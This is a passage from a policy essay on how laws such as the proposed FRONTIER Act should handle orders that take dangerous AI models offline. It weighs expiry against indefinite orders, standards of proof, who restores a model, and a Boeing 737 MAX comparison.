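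If a revocation order expires, officials must justify keeping the model offline, whereas if it lasts until someone lifts it, the developer must justify bringing the model back. The difference matters most when officials fail to act. Suppose reviews are due every 90 days and, because of delays or vacancies, officials miss the deadline for one in ten. A missed deadline would keep a harmless model offline for another 90 days if the order lasts until lifted, but would let a dangerous model return if the order expires. A danger lasting a little over a year would require four renewals after the first 90-day order, so the chance of the model returning because of a missed deadline would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

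That is too high for a danger that could kill thousands of people. A single automatic one-week extension, with immediate notice to Congress, would give officials time to correct an oversight without letting them keep a model offline by doing nothing.

Expiry also doesn't guarantee a serious review. A national emergency under American law ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act requires a new factual finding for renewal, which should make it harder to treat as a formality, though a Secretary could still copy most of the old finding.

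Whoever must prove the case needs to know how much proof is enough, and the law should tie that standard to the possible harm. "Adequate evidence" could mean evidence that the danger is more likely than not, which would be the wrong standard for a rare catastrophe. If a 1 percent probability of catastrophe justifies revocation, a repair that reduces the probability from 40 to 10 percent is a great improvement but not enough to restore the model.

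### Whether the same holder should restore the model

Both House bills leave the decision to restore a model to the official who ordered its shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would even choose the hearing officer. Giving one official both decisions has some advantages, since that official already knows the evidence and the public knows whom to blame if a harmless model stays offline or a dangerous one returns.

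Lifting an order early can look like admitting it was a mistake, which gives the official who issued it a reason to wait. An official who alone can restore a valuable product can also demand concessions unrelated to the danger. Written conditions limit this, but the same official writes them and decides whether the developer has met them.

The return of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how openness and second opinions can help when the same agency imposes and lifts a ban. In August 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the changes it intended to require and invited public comments. It lifted its grounding order that November, 20 months after issuing it. Europe's regulator made its own assessment and did not clear the aircraft to fly until January 2021. Outsiders could examine the FAA's conditions, and other regulators did not have to accept its judgment.

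For a hosted model, the agency could keep the power to lift its own order at any time, while a judge or a group including an outside evaluator would have to approve any renewal. The agency could then restore the model quickly if it changed its mind, but it could not extend the shutdown alone.

The developer should have to provide test results for its repair, because it has the model and the logs. The agency should then have to show that enough danger remains to justify another period offline. If an incident has killed people, lawmakers could reasonably make the developer show that the repair works instead. A jailbreak that nobody has used in an attack doesn't justify shifting the burden in this way.
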